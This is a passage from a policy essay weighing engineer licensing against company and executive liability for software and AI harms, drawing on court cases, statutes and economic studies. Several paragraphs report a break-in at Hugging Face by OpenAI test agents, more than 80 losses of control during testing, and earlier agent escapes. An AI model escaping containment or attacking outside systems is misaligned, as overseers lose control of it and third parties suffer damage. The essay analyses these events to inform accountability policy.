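Sharma, who wants AI engineers to organise first, accepts that Choi's approach would capture some of the value of a profession, but thinks it "leaves much more on the table". Choi would start with malpractice suits. He thinks they would make a code of ethics matter, because a code that reflects what developers actually do would become evidence of what the law requires. The suits would also make experts explain their field's customs in court, where the public could examine them.

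A court could adopt his plan without waiting for Congress or a state legislature. But most lawsuits settle before any expert testifies, so the customs might become known slowly. A court, unlike a licensing board, also has to wait until somebody has suffered a loss. Sharma therefore seems right that lawsuits alone would change less than a working profession would, though she has no proof that her board would work.

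More recent writers have focused on companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI systems call for wider duties of care, and that developers who document their work thoroughly will face less liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives a qualified defence of ordinary negligence in an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation. According to a summary on The ALI Adviser, only negligence is broad enough to cover all the main ways a developer might cause serious harm, including poor security, open-source releases and models that a company uses only internally.

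That breadth would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Because the break-in happened during a test, a claim that depended on a defective product might have been hard to win. A plaintiff suing for negligence would need to show only that OpenAI had tested its agents carelessly and caused damage that the law recognises.

The American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI, and Choi has been one of the project's advisers since 2025, according to his curriculum vitae. The principles will not bind judges, but a court that wants to depart from *Hospital Computer Systems* could cite them.

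## The case for holding companies and named executives liable instead

Sharma would license engineers because she thinks their decisions cause the harm. People who prefer to hold companies liable reply that managers make most of the decisions that matter, such as when to launch, how many testers to hire and whether a known fault can wait for the next update. A company can also pay damages far beyond any engineer's means. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

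Suppose a month of extra testing would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. The testing would reduce the expected loss by $4 million, so a company that had to pay for the accident would do it. An engineer with $500,000 in savings can't lose more than that, so the testing would reduce the engineer's expected loss by at most $20,000. The engineer also usually has no authority to spend the $2 million.

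Companies can also buy insurance for the whole product, and an insurer can charge more to a company that tests its software poorly. But a start-up that has spent its investors' money may be no more able to pay damages than its engineers are, unless the law requires it to carry insurance. When a rich company pays, its shareholders bear the cost, and the managers who rushed the product may have left by the time a court decides the case.

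### The safety driver in Tempe

Opponents of individual liability also worry that the blame will fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her analogy, a human operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the machine and its maker, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. This can happen even if the operator had little control over the machine.

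On March 18, 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then going about 44 miles per hour and was more than 300 feet away from her, which was plenty of room to stop.

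Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict her path correctly. When it finally detected an imminent collision, a one-second delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms held back the brakes. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, and had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

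Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A county prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

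The safety driver was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. But she could not have known how the software would classify a woman with a bicycle, and she had no say in the one-second delay, while the people who did were never charged.

Requiring an engineer's seal could also shift blame from the company to an engineer with little control over the product, if the company could release it without the seal or assign the sealing to a junior employee who was afraid to refuse.

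### The Volkswagen engineer who went to prison

Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. The software detected a test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

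James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software and then helped mislead regulators about it, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In 2017 a federal judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, both more than prosecutors had requested. His lawyer blamed misguided loyalty to his employer. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had also lied to regulators, got seven years. The company pleaded guilty and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. US prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

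Liang's job did not require a PE licence, so no engineering board required him to report the cheating or could punish him for keeping quiet, but he was still criminally prosecuted. Unlike Vasquez, he understood exactly what the software did, so Elish's idea does not fit him well. His case shows that software engineers already risk prison for fraud, and that holding a company liable does not rule out punishing the people who did the work.

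A licence might have given Liang an earlier reason to refuse, but it probably wouldn't have protected him much more, since most states already protect employees who refuse to commit a crime. It would have made more difference if the software had been legal but careless, because there would then have been little basis for a criminal case.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A victim can sue a company for defective software under product liability law without identifying the employee who made the mistake, but must persuade the court that the software counts as a product. Courts were traditionally hesitant to treat it as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

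*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal case in Florida, involved a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense relationship with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. The company argued that it provided a service, but the judge treated the app as a product because the claims were about specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge also let claims proceed against a company that had supplied technology for the app, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). These were early rulings on what the family could try to prove, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

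The next test of company liability may come in San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough testing. Lawyers filed four more cases on October 14 and expect them to join the others (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

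In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". It has made a similar argument in a Florida federal court, where three suits concern a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also denied responsibility for a criminal's use of factual information.

Even if the courts accept that chatbots are products, the plaintiffs face other obstacles. Many things contribute to a suicide, so causation is hard to prove. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment, if it protects what a chatbot writes, could defeat most of these claims, including those for negligence. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but other judges may disagree. Section 230, a federal law, has often protected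 websites from suits over what other people post. That defence seems weaker when the company's own model wrote the words, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts had rejected it for chatbots.

Design claims also usually require plaintiffs to show a safer alternative design. Because nobody can read how a model produces its answers, an expert may be unable to say which part of it to change. The plaintiffs' best response is probably to point to a missing safeguard around the model, such as a rule that ends a conversation when a user describes a suicide plan. This is a familiar kind of design claim, and it does not require explaining why the model produced particular words.

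### The states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. They mainly allege, under consumer protection laws, that the company promised safety it did not deliver. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has safeguards for children and that it wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company.

Florida sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with five OpenAI companies, but no engineers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that he "has personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit". Texas has sued him too, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Executives, like other employees, can be liable for wrongs in which they personally take part, so neither state needed a licensing law to sue him. But each will have to prove what Altman knew and approved, which would be easier if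 the law had required him to sign his approvals.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI officials told his office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, and that it has since published two reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

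Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance. He wants the judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. A defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who had read a misleading promise about safety.

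A court order could change how the whole company runs its tests, whereas a licensing board could only discipline individuals. But Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years.

Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI when someone misuses it or an agent goes rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

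### Whom the frontier AI laws penalise

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. All three laws focus on the most severe harms and require large developers to publish how they manage those dangers and to report serious incidents to the state. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical.

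The California and New York laws penalize the company. California's law, SB 53, allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI is worth more than $850 billion, according to Florida's complaint, so a $1 million penalty would take about the same share of its value as $1 would from a household worth $850,000. Neither law would take away an engineer's or executive's right to work.

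An earlier, tougher California bill, SB 1047, would have let the state sue AI developers whose models caused mass casualties or enormous damage, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of that dispute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Federal law could still preempt the state laws.

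A disclosure law can make other lawsuits easier. If a company publishes a promise to isolate its agents during tests and then breaks it, a plaintiff can use the promise as evidence. But the law could also lead companies to promise as little as it allows.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. The directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, including those that American companies sell in Europe.

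Someone injured by defective software will not have to prove that anyone was careless. The company can also be liable for faults it introduces in an update. A court can order it to hand over evidence, and can presume the software was defective if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. Victims can recover for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property or data. A contract can't take these rights away. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

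Under the EU's product liability directive, a European wearer of the insulin pump whose update erased the record of recent doses could get compensation from the manufacturer much more easily than through a malpractice suit. But the directive covers only people, not businesses, so it would not have helped a company in Hugging Face's position.

### Naming one executive

Some laws put a named person inside the company at risk without requiring that person to be an engineer. Here are three of them beside the engineer's seal:

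| | Who answers | What the person must do | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's seal | The engineer in responsible charge | Direct the work with professional care | Loss of the licence, plus damages in a civil suit |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | The chief executive and the chief financial officer | Certify the company's financial reports and evaluate the controls behind them | 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine for a wilfully false certificate |
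| Senior Managers Regime (UK, 2016) | An approved manager for each important area of a bank or other financial firm | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in that area | An unlimited fine and a ban; prison for recklessly causing a bank to fail |
| Automated Vehicles Act (Great Britain, 2024) | An individual nominated by the self-driving company | Answer for the safety information the company gives the government | 14 years in prison if false or missing information leads to a death or serious injury |

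Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives said they had not known what their accountants were doing. The act sets long prison terms for executives who certify false financial reports, but prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, and some testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. The standard for engineers is stricter, because they can lose their licenses for a careless design.

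A milder part of the act may be more useful for software. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission can take back the chief executive's bonuses and stock profits from the year after the false report, even if the executive did nothing wrong. In 2011 the former head of the car-parts chain CSK Auto agreed to return $2.8 million under this rule. A similar rule for AI could require executives to return bonuses after a serious safety failure, without anyone having to prove what they knew.

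The **Senior Managers Regime** is the closest of the three to professional discipline, because a regulator must approve managers before they start work and can punish them for carelessness. It has also been applied in a software case. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system built by a sister company. The system failed, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the sister company and its suppliers were ready.

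Abarca did not write the software, and the regulator did not need to find the programmer who had made the mistake. Like Gillum in the Hyatt case, Abarca had relied too much on another company's work. But the regulator held him responsible only for failing to take reasonable steps, whereas the Missouri court held Gillum responsible for the whole project. The bank's fine was almost 600 times as large as Abarca's. Few senior managers have paid such fines. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then the head of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

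Britain has tried to avoid another Tempe with its Automated Vehicles Act. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The company is responsible for the car's behaviour. If the company gives the government false safety information or withholds safety information, both it and the individual it nominated can be guilty of a crime, though the individual has a defence if they took reasonable precautions. The government plans to start the full scheme in late 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet.

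The immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it does not cover safety drivers in prototypes. The nominated individual's responsibility is also narrower than an engineer's. If the company honestly reports a poor design and the government approves it, the individual has committed no offence under these rules.

A rule like the Senior Managers Regime might have worked better than an engineer's seal in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI would have had to name the executive responsible for keeping test agents contained. After the break-in, a regulator could have asked what that executive had done about earlier escapes, even though there was no product to approve. Unlike most engineers, the executive would also have had the authority to delay the tests or pay for better isolation. The rule could still produce a scapegoat if OpenAI named someone the chief executive could overrule, so the regulator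 would need to check how much power that person really had.

### Who would do the checking?

An executive who signs for software usually has to rely on other people to say whether it is safe. Supporters of licensing can fairly point out that none of these three laws requires the executive to understand the code. Part of Abarca's mistake was accepting assurances he should have tested.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier AI developers to hire independent auditors, which the California and New York laws do not. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Financial audits are different, because accountants had licences, exams and accepted rules long before Sarbanes-Oxley. A chief executive who certifies the accounts can rely on people whom a state has examined and can discipline.

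That is a strong argument for training and vetting AI auditors, but a weaker one for requiring every AI developer to get a licence. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so Illinois would need far fewer qualified people than Sharma's plan would. Some people already do this work without a licence, as METR showed when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nor does a licence guarantee a sound audit. Arthur Andersen's licensed accountants approved Enron's books while their firm earned large fees from the company. AI auditors would face the same temptation if the developers chose and paid them.

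The auditors would also need a standard to audit against. They could check whether a company had followed its own published safety plan. Judging whether the plan was good enough would be much harder, and two competent auditors could disagree about the same model.

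## The case for less licensing: cost, entry and free speech

Licensing may stop some people from writing software, whereas a law that makes an executive sign for a program leaves everyone else free to write one. Many economists dislike licensing for that reason. They argue that it limits how many people can do a job, which lets licence holders charge more, and that people already in the job set the terms for newcomers. Milton Friedman, who made the best-known version of this argument in *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962, would have let people practise medicine without a licence.

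The argument matters more now that licensing has spread. Hur and colleagues report that state licensing laws covered about 4.5 percent of American workers in the 1950s, and about 29 percent held a government licence by 2008. The Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm that fights many licensing laws in court, also objects that such laws restrict free speech.

### How a licence can raise prices

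Hur and colleagues express the economic argument as a formula. In a simplified form, if *n* engineers serve a market, the price of an hour of their work is:

*price = lowest rate + (highest price − lowest rate) × k ÷ (n + k)*

The lowest rate is the least any engineer would work for, and the highest price is the most any customer would pay. The number *k* depends on how quickly engineers tire of extra hours and how much less customers buy when prices rise.

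Suppose the lowest rate is $50, the highest price is $200 and *k* is 2. With 28 engineers, the price is $60 an hour. If a hard exam reduces their number to 10, the price rises to $75, and with only 4 it reaches $100. At $100, customers buy 29 percent fewer hours than at $60. But if unlicensed people can do the same work, they count towards *n*, and the price falls again.

Licensing can also make it harder for an industry to add workers when demand rises suddenly. A 1980 study of construction workers by the economist Jeffrey Perloff found that state rules made the supply of electricians much less responsive to demand. Software companies have often met sudden demand by hiring people with unrelated degrees or none, which strict licensing would prevent.

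### What happened to engineers' pay

Hur and colleagues tested the theory on civil, electrical and industrial engineers. They scored each state's licensing law, giving up to three points each for its education and experience requirements and one point each for continuing education and several kinds of exam. In 2009, Texas, Illinois and four other states scored 9, while Virginia scored 1. They compared hourly pay in the strictest states with pay elsewhere, using 2001 to 2012 data from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

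| Engineers | Extra pay in strict states, raw comparison | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| All three fields | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Civil | 1.3% | −0.8% |
| Electrical | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Industrial | 4.2% | −1.4% |

None of the results is statistically significant after controlling for differences such as education and experience, and for lasting differences between states. For all three fields together, the margin of error runs from about 2 percent less pay to about 4 percent more, so a modest effect is still possible.

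The raw pay gap probably has little to do with licensing. It was largest for industrial engineers, few of whom are licensed, and smallest for civil engineers, who are licensed far more often. If strict laws were raising pay, the gap would more likely be larger for civil engineers than for industrial engineers.

Exemptions are a good explanation for the weak results. A manufacturer in a strict state can still hire unlicensed engineers, so a harder exam does little to limit whom it can hire. The survey also recorded where engineers lived, but not whether they had a licence. Only about 9 percent of electrical engineers had one, so a licence that raised its holder's pay by 10 percent would raise average pay in the field by less than 1 percent.

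The study has other weaknesses. Its controls depend largely on states that changed their laws, but the average score rose only from 7.06 in 2001 to 7.25 in 2012. Some of the scoring also looks wrong, because the study lists twelve states, including New Jersey and Washington, as requiring no professional exam, although engineers there normally had to pass the PE exam. The study also found that pay was about 10 percent lower in states with such an exam, the reverse of what the theory predicts, but that result depends on this list and on just two states that changed their rules.

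The study therefore can't show what a licence is worth to its holder or what clients pay for sealed work. It also provides little evidence about a software licence without an industrial exemption. A software law that kept the exemption would probably raise costs very little, but it wouldn't cover most software companies' employees. Removing the exemption would bring those employees under the law, and the critics' theory would then apply much more strongly.

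### Self-taught programmers, volunteers and small firms

The usual PE route would be hardest on self-taught programmers. Someone earning $90,000 a year who left work for a four-year degree would give up $360,000 in pay and owe tuition as well, and would then need four years of qualifying experience. A state could license experienced programmers without a degree when its law took effect, but that would not help people who started learning later.

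Open-source contributors would have even less reason to apply for a state license. Many are unpaid, and many live outside the United States, but companies put their code into commercial products. If each contributor needed a license, most would probably stop contributing or ignore the law. If only the company's engineer needed one, the volunteers could continue, but the engineer would have to answer for code written by strangers.

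Hiring a licensed engineer would take a larger share of revenue at a small firm than at a large one. If the engineer costs $200,000 a year, a company with $1 million in sales would spend 20 percent of its revenue, while one with $1 billion would spend 0.02 percent. Small companies could share an outside engineer, but NSPE's strict view of responsible charge would require that engineer to be involved in each product from the start.

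Licensing would be worth these drawbacks if it prevented enough deaths and injuries, but whether it would is a separate question. The drawbacks give supporters a reason to limit the requirement to dangerous products.

### The dentists who policed their rivals

Critics also worry about who runs the boards. The best example is the dispute that led to the Supreme Court's 2015 antitrust ruling on licensing boards, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. Dentists in North Carolina had been earning good money whitening teeth when salons and mall kiosks began to do it for less. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries.

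Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the competitors to stop whitening teeth, although state law did not specify whether that counted as dentistry. The competitors left the market. The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking antitrust law, and the board claimed immunity as a state agency.

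The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board because practicing dentists controlled it and no state official had supervised its letters. A supervisor must not be a competitor, must review the substance of a decision, and must have the power to veto it.

The ruling matters to engineering boards because most of their members are engineers or surveyors. Suppose employees of large AI companies held most of the seats on a state software board, and the board told a start-up that its product was unlicensed engineering. The start-up could bring an antitrust claim unless a state official had properly reviewed that order. But the ruling would not help if the legislature itself had passed a law that clearly kept the start-up out.

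### A traffic light, a drainage pipe and a map

Engineering boards have sent similar letters to people who were mainly offering opinions or information. Three of the resulting lawsuits show how hard it is to separate engineers' speech from their work.

The first began in 2013, when Mats Järlström's wife got a ticket from a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon. Järlström had studied electronics engineering but had no licence. He looked into how cities timed their yellow lights and found that the usual formula was:

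*yellow time = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)*

At 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second, a yellow light timed for a driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 10 feet per second squared lasts 1 + 44 ÷ 20 = 3.2 seconds. That is long enough for a driver who is too close to stop and continues at full speed. But a driver who slows to 20 miles an hour to turn needs about 3.9 seconds, and so can run the red light despite driving reasonably.

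Järlström sent his findings to journalists and to Oregon's engineering board. The board investigated him and in 2017 fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence and calling himself an engineer. He sued, represented by the Institute for Justice. The board conceded that it had violated his rights and returned the money.

In *Järlström v. Aldridge* (2018), a federal court in Oregon went further and struck down the state's ban on unlicensed people calling themselves "engineer", because many people use the word truthfully without claiming to hold a licence. The court also declared that Järlström could study and talk about traffic lights. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says First Amendment Protects Engineers Who Offer Expert Testimony* calls the ruling a "complete win", which is slightly too strong, because the declaration did not cover paid work for an agency that sets the lights unless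 a licensed engineer took responsibility for it.

Wayne Nutt was a chemical engineer from 1967 to 2013 and never needed a licence, because he worked under North Carolina's industrial exemption. After retiring, he agreed to be an expert witness for homeowners whose neighbourhood had flooded in a hurricane, according to *Nutt v. Ritter* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. He calculated how much water a partly blocked pipe could carry and wrote a report. The state board told him that both the report and his testimony were unlicensed engineering, which is a crime.

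Nutt sued. The board said it wanted to prohibit only the engineering work behind the testimony, not the testimony itself. According to *NC ruling*, a summary by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, the court held that the licensing law was unconstitutional when applied to expert testimony and expert engineering reports. Nutt could therefore do the calculations as well as talk about them. The board did not appeal, according to the Institute for Justice's *Victory for North Carolina Engineer in First Amendment Case* (2024). Suderman's press release about the ruling, *Federal Judge Hands Free-Speech Victory to Retired Engineer* (2023), quoted a complaint that licensing boards increasingly act like "boards of censors".

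Five months later, the same board won a similar case in a higher court. Michael Jones, a former welder and self-taught drone pilot, wanted to sell aerial maps that customers could use to take measurements. The board told him he needed a surveyor's licence, which, with his education, could have meant nine years of work under a surveyor. He could sell the same photographs without a licence if they had no measurable data. His lawyers illustrated this in *Petition for Rehearing* (Guidry, Gedge and Knight, 2026) with two nearly identical pictures, one of them illegal because of a scale bar in the corner.

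Writing for the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, Judge Wynn (2024), in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, held that the licensing law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. Wynn gave three questions to help tell the two apart:

- Does the work have economic, legal, health or safety consequences?
- Does the speech take place in public?
- Is the state trying to suppress unpopular opinions?

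A wrong map can do real harm. Wynn cited a Massachusetts case in which a court ordered part of a condominium removed because it was 13.2 inches over the boundary. Jones would also have sold his maps privately, and nobody considered them controversial. The same appeals court had earlier struck down a licence for tour guides in Charleston, but the guides spoke on public streets and their mistakes did little harm.

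Because the court treated the licence as a rule about conduct, the state did not have to produce evidence that the licence worked or that a milder rule would fail. The rule only had to fit an important public interest reasonably well. A software licence would pass that test fairly easily.

The two North Carolina rulings are hard to reconcile, since both men wanted to hand over documents containing measurements or calculations. One possible distinction is that opposing lawyers can challenge an expert's report before anyone relies on it, whereas a customer might use a faulty map to put up a fence. An unlicensed programmer who reviews a car's braking software for a lawsuit would then resemble Nutt, while one who supplies the software to the carmaker would be more like Jones.

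### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado, where the law banned counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Chiles only talked with clients, and argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. Lower courts treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). It held that the lower courts should have reviewed the law much more strictly, because the law let Chiles express one view to clients and forbade the opposite view.

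The Court wrote that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment. Courts should ask whether a law restricts speech only because it is closely tied to unlawful conduct, or restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, can apply to someone burning a flag in protest, because the ban applies whatever message the fire conveys.

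The decision did not abolish professional licences. The Court noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications, which is different from dictating a professional's opinions. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law restricting speech on a subject without favouring one side would raise a harder question. Requiring AI engineers to pass an exam is therefore much safer legally than forbidding them to tell clients that a particular kind of model is safe.

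Three weeks later the Court declined to hear Jones's appeal and a similar one from California. That leaves the broader question unresolved, according to CLEAR's *North Carolina case on drone mapping license*. Guidry and colleagues asked the Court to reconsider. They argued that Wynn's three questions could have led to a win for Colorado, because therapy is private and affects people's health. This is a strong objection to Wynn's test, but it doesn't prove that Jones should win. The request was still pending in mid-June, according to MG+M's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026).

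Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other laws on medical practice. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* warns that boards and courts may no longer be able to punish doctors for dangerous advice.

The Court did give malpractice suits some protection, because the person suing must prove an injury. A board can act before anyone is hurt, as Missouri's could in the Hyatt case. That power is valuable, but professionals can now challenge it when they have only given advice. A board can more easily defend disciplining an engineer who seals drawings, because builders follow those drawings and people use what they build.

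### Is computer code speech?

Programmers read source code, and computers run it. Courts have had to decide which matters more.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed it as a weapon and required an export licence. A federal court in California held in 1996 that source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed that the licence was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

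Code protected as speech can still be regulated. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but thought the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. Most safety rules for software similarly target what programs do.

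### Which kind of software licence would be safest in court?

A state could reserve a title for licensed engineers, bar unlicensed people from writing certain code, or require a licensed engineer's signature before a company deploys certain software.

| Rule | Closest precedent | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only licence holders may use a title | *Järlström* | High for "engineer", low for "licensed software engineer" |
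| Only licence holders may write safety-critical code | *Bernstein* and *Junger* | High |
| A licence holder must sign before deployment | *Corley* | Low for physical devices, uncertain for chatbots |

A title rule is fairly safe from free speech challenges if it covers only titles that claim a licence, because states can punish people for misleading customers. Rules that cover broader titles are riskier. In Louisiana, the Center for Individual Rights, a law firm, is challenging limits on the word "psychology", and argues in *CIR Statement on Chiles v. Salazar* that the 2026 decision helps its case. But a narrow title rule would do little to make software safer, since a company could still release a pump with software written by people with no title.

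A ban on writing code without a licence would be the hardest to defend. It could cover a student who posts a braking program for others to study, or a researcher who publishes a corrected version of a dangerous program. Limiting the ban to paid work would remove some of those cases, but the First Amendment protects authors and journalists even when they are paid. Sharma's licence avoids part of the problem by exempting research and open-source projects. Her rule would also cover training a model, which looks more like operating a machine than publishing an idea.

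Requiring a licensed engineer's signature is probably the best choice for safety-critical devices. Anyone could write, publish or criticise the code for an insulin pump, but a company could not sell the pump until a licensed engineer had signed. The requirement would apply because a wrong dose can kill, regardless of the ideas the code expresses, much as a ban on fires applies to burning a flag. It would also keep fewer people out of work than a ban on unlicensed people writing code, because self-taught programmers could still do most of the job.

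The signature rule is harder to defend when the product consists of words. A company could argue that a chatbot's answers are speech and that the state may not require an engineer's approval before the public can read them. Courts have not settled this. The rule is harder still to defend when a model is released for anyone to download, because publishing the files and deploying the product can be the same act. A required signature would then look much like the license that Bernstein fought.

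## Whether licensing and personal liability make the public safer

Licensing costs money and keeps some people out of work, so it is worth having only if it prevents deaths and injuries. The best test would be to require an engineer's seal in randomly chosen states and count accidents for years afterwards. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, so researchers look for a rule that changed in some places but not in others, and compare accident records from before and after.

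Measuring whether a licensing rule makes engineering safer is hard because serious accidents are rare. Suppose each state has one serious gas accident every two years on average, and requiring an engineer's seal would prevent a fifth of them. The rate would fall from 0.5 a year to 0.4. Accident counts vary so much by chance that a researcher would need about 360 years of one state's records from before the change, and another 360 from after it, to have an even chance of detecting the difference. If thirty states changed their rules at the same time, 12 years of records from before and 12 from after would provide the same amount of data.

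Hur and colleagues compared engineers' pay in states with strict and lenient licensing rules, but did not measure accidents. Better statistical evidence on safety comes from other occupations.

### Midwives, plumbers, dentists and electricians

The most encouraging result comes from midwives. In 1900 they attended about half of American births, many without any formal training. Over the next forty years, states and some cities began to license them at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) used those differences in timing to estimate that licensing reduced mothers' deaths by about 7 percent. At a rate of 700 deaths per 100,000 births, roughly the rate at the time, that would be 49 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

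This study compares deaths with and without a licence, which is what a legislature would want to know about software. But a midwife licensing law could spread knowledge that doctors already had and many midwives lacked, such as how to prevent infection and when a birth needed a doctor. Licensing could likewise teach some developers that scans from one patient must not appear in both the training data and the test data, but it would do much less to prevent mistakes that experts also make.

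In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato and colleagues studied about a million requests for plumbing, painting and other home services on an online platform. Where licensing rules were stricter, fewer workers competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers did not give better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again. Customers also gave far more weight to prices and reviews than to whether a worker had a licence.

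Customer ratings are a poor measure of safety. A customer can see whether a plumber was late and left a mess, but not whether a gas joint will leak in five years. Most people who use an insulin pump likewise cannot tell whether its software will fail.

Two older studies used measures closer to safety. A 2000 study of several hundred Air Force recruits by Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that those from states with stricter licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth, although dental care there cost more. In 1981 Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found more accidental electrocutions in states with fewer electricians per person, and linked the shortage to strict licensing. One explanation is that people who can't find or afford an electrician do the wiring themselves. The comparison between states is weak, because those with few electricians may differ in other ways that make electrocution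 more likely. But licensing could cause a similar problem in software. A small clinic that couldn't afford software sealed by a licensed engineer might keep using an old program or have an employee write one.

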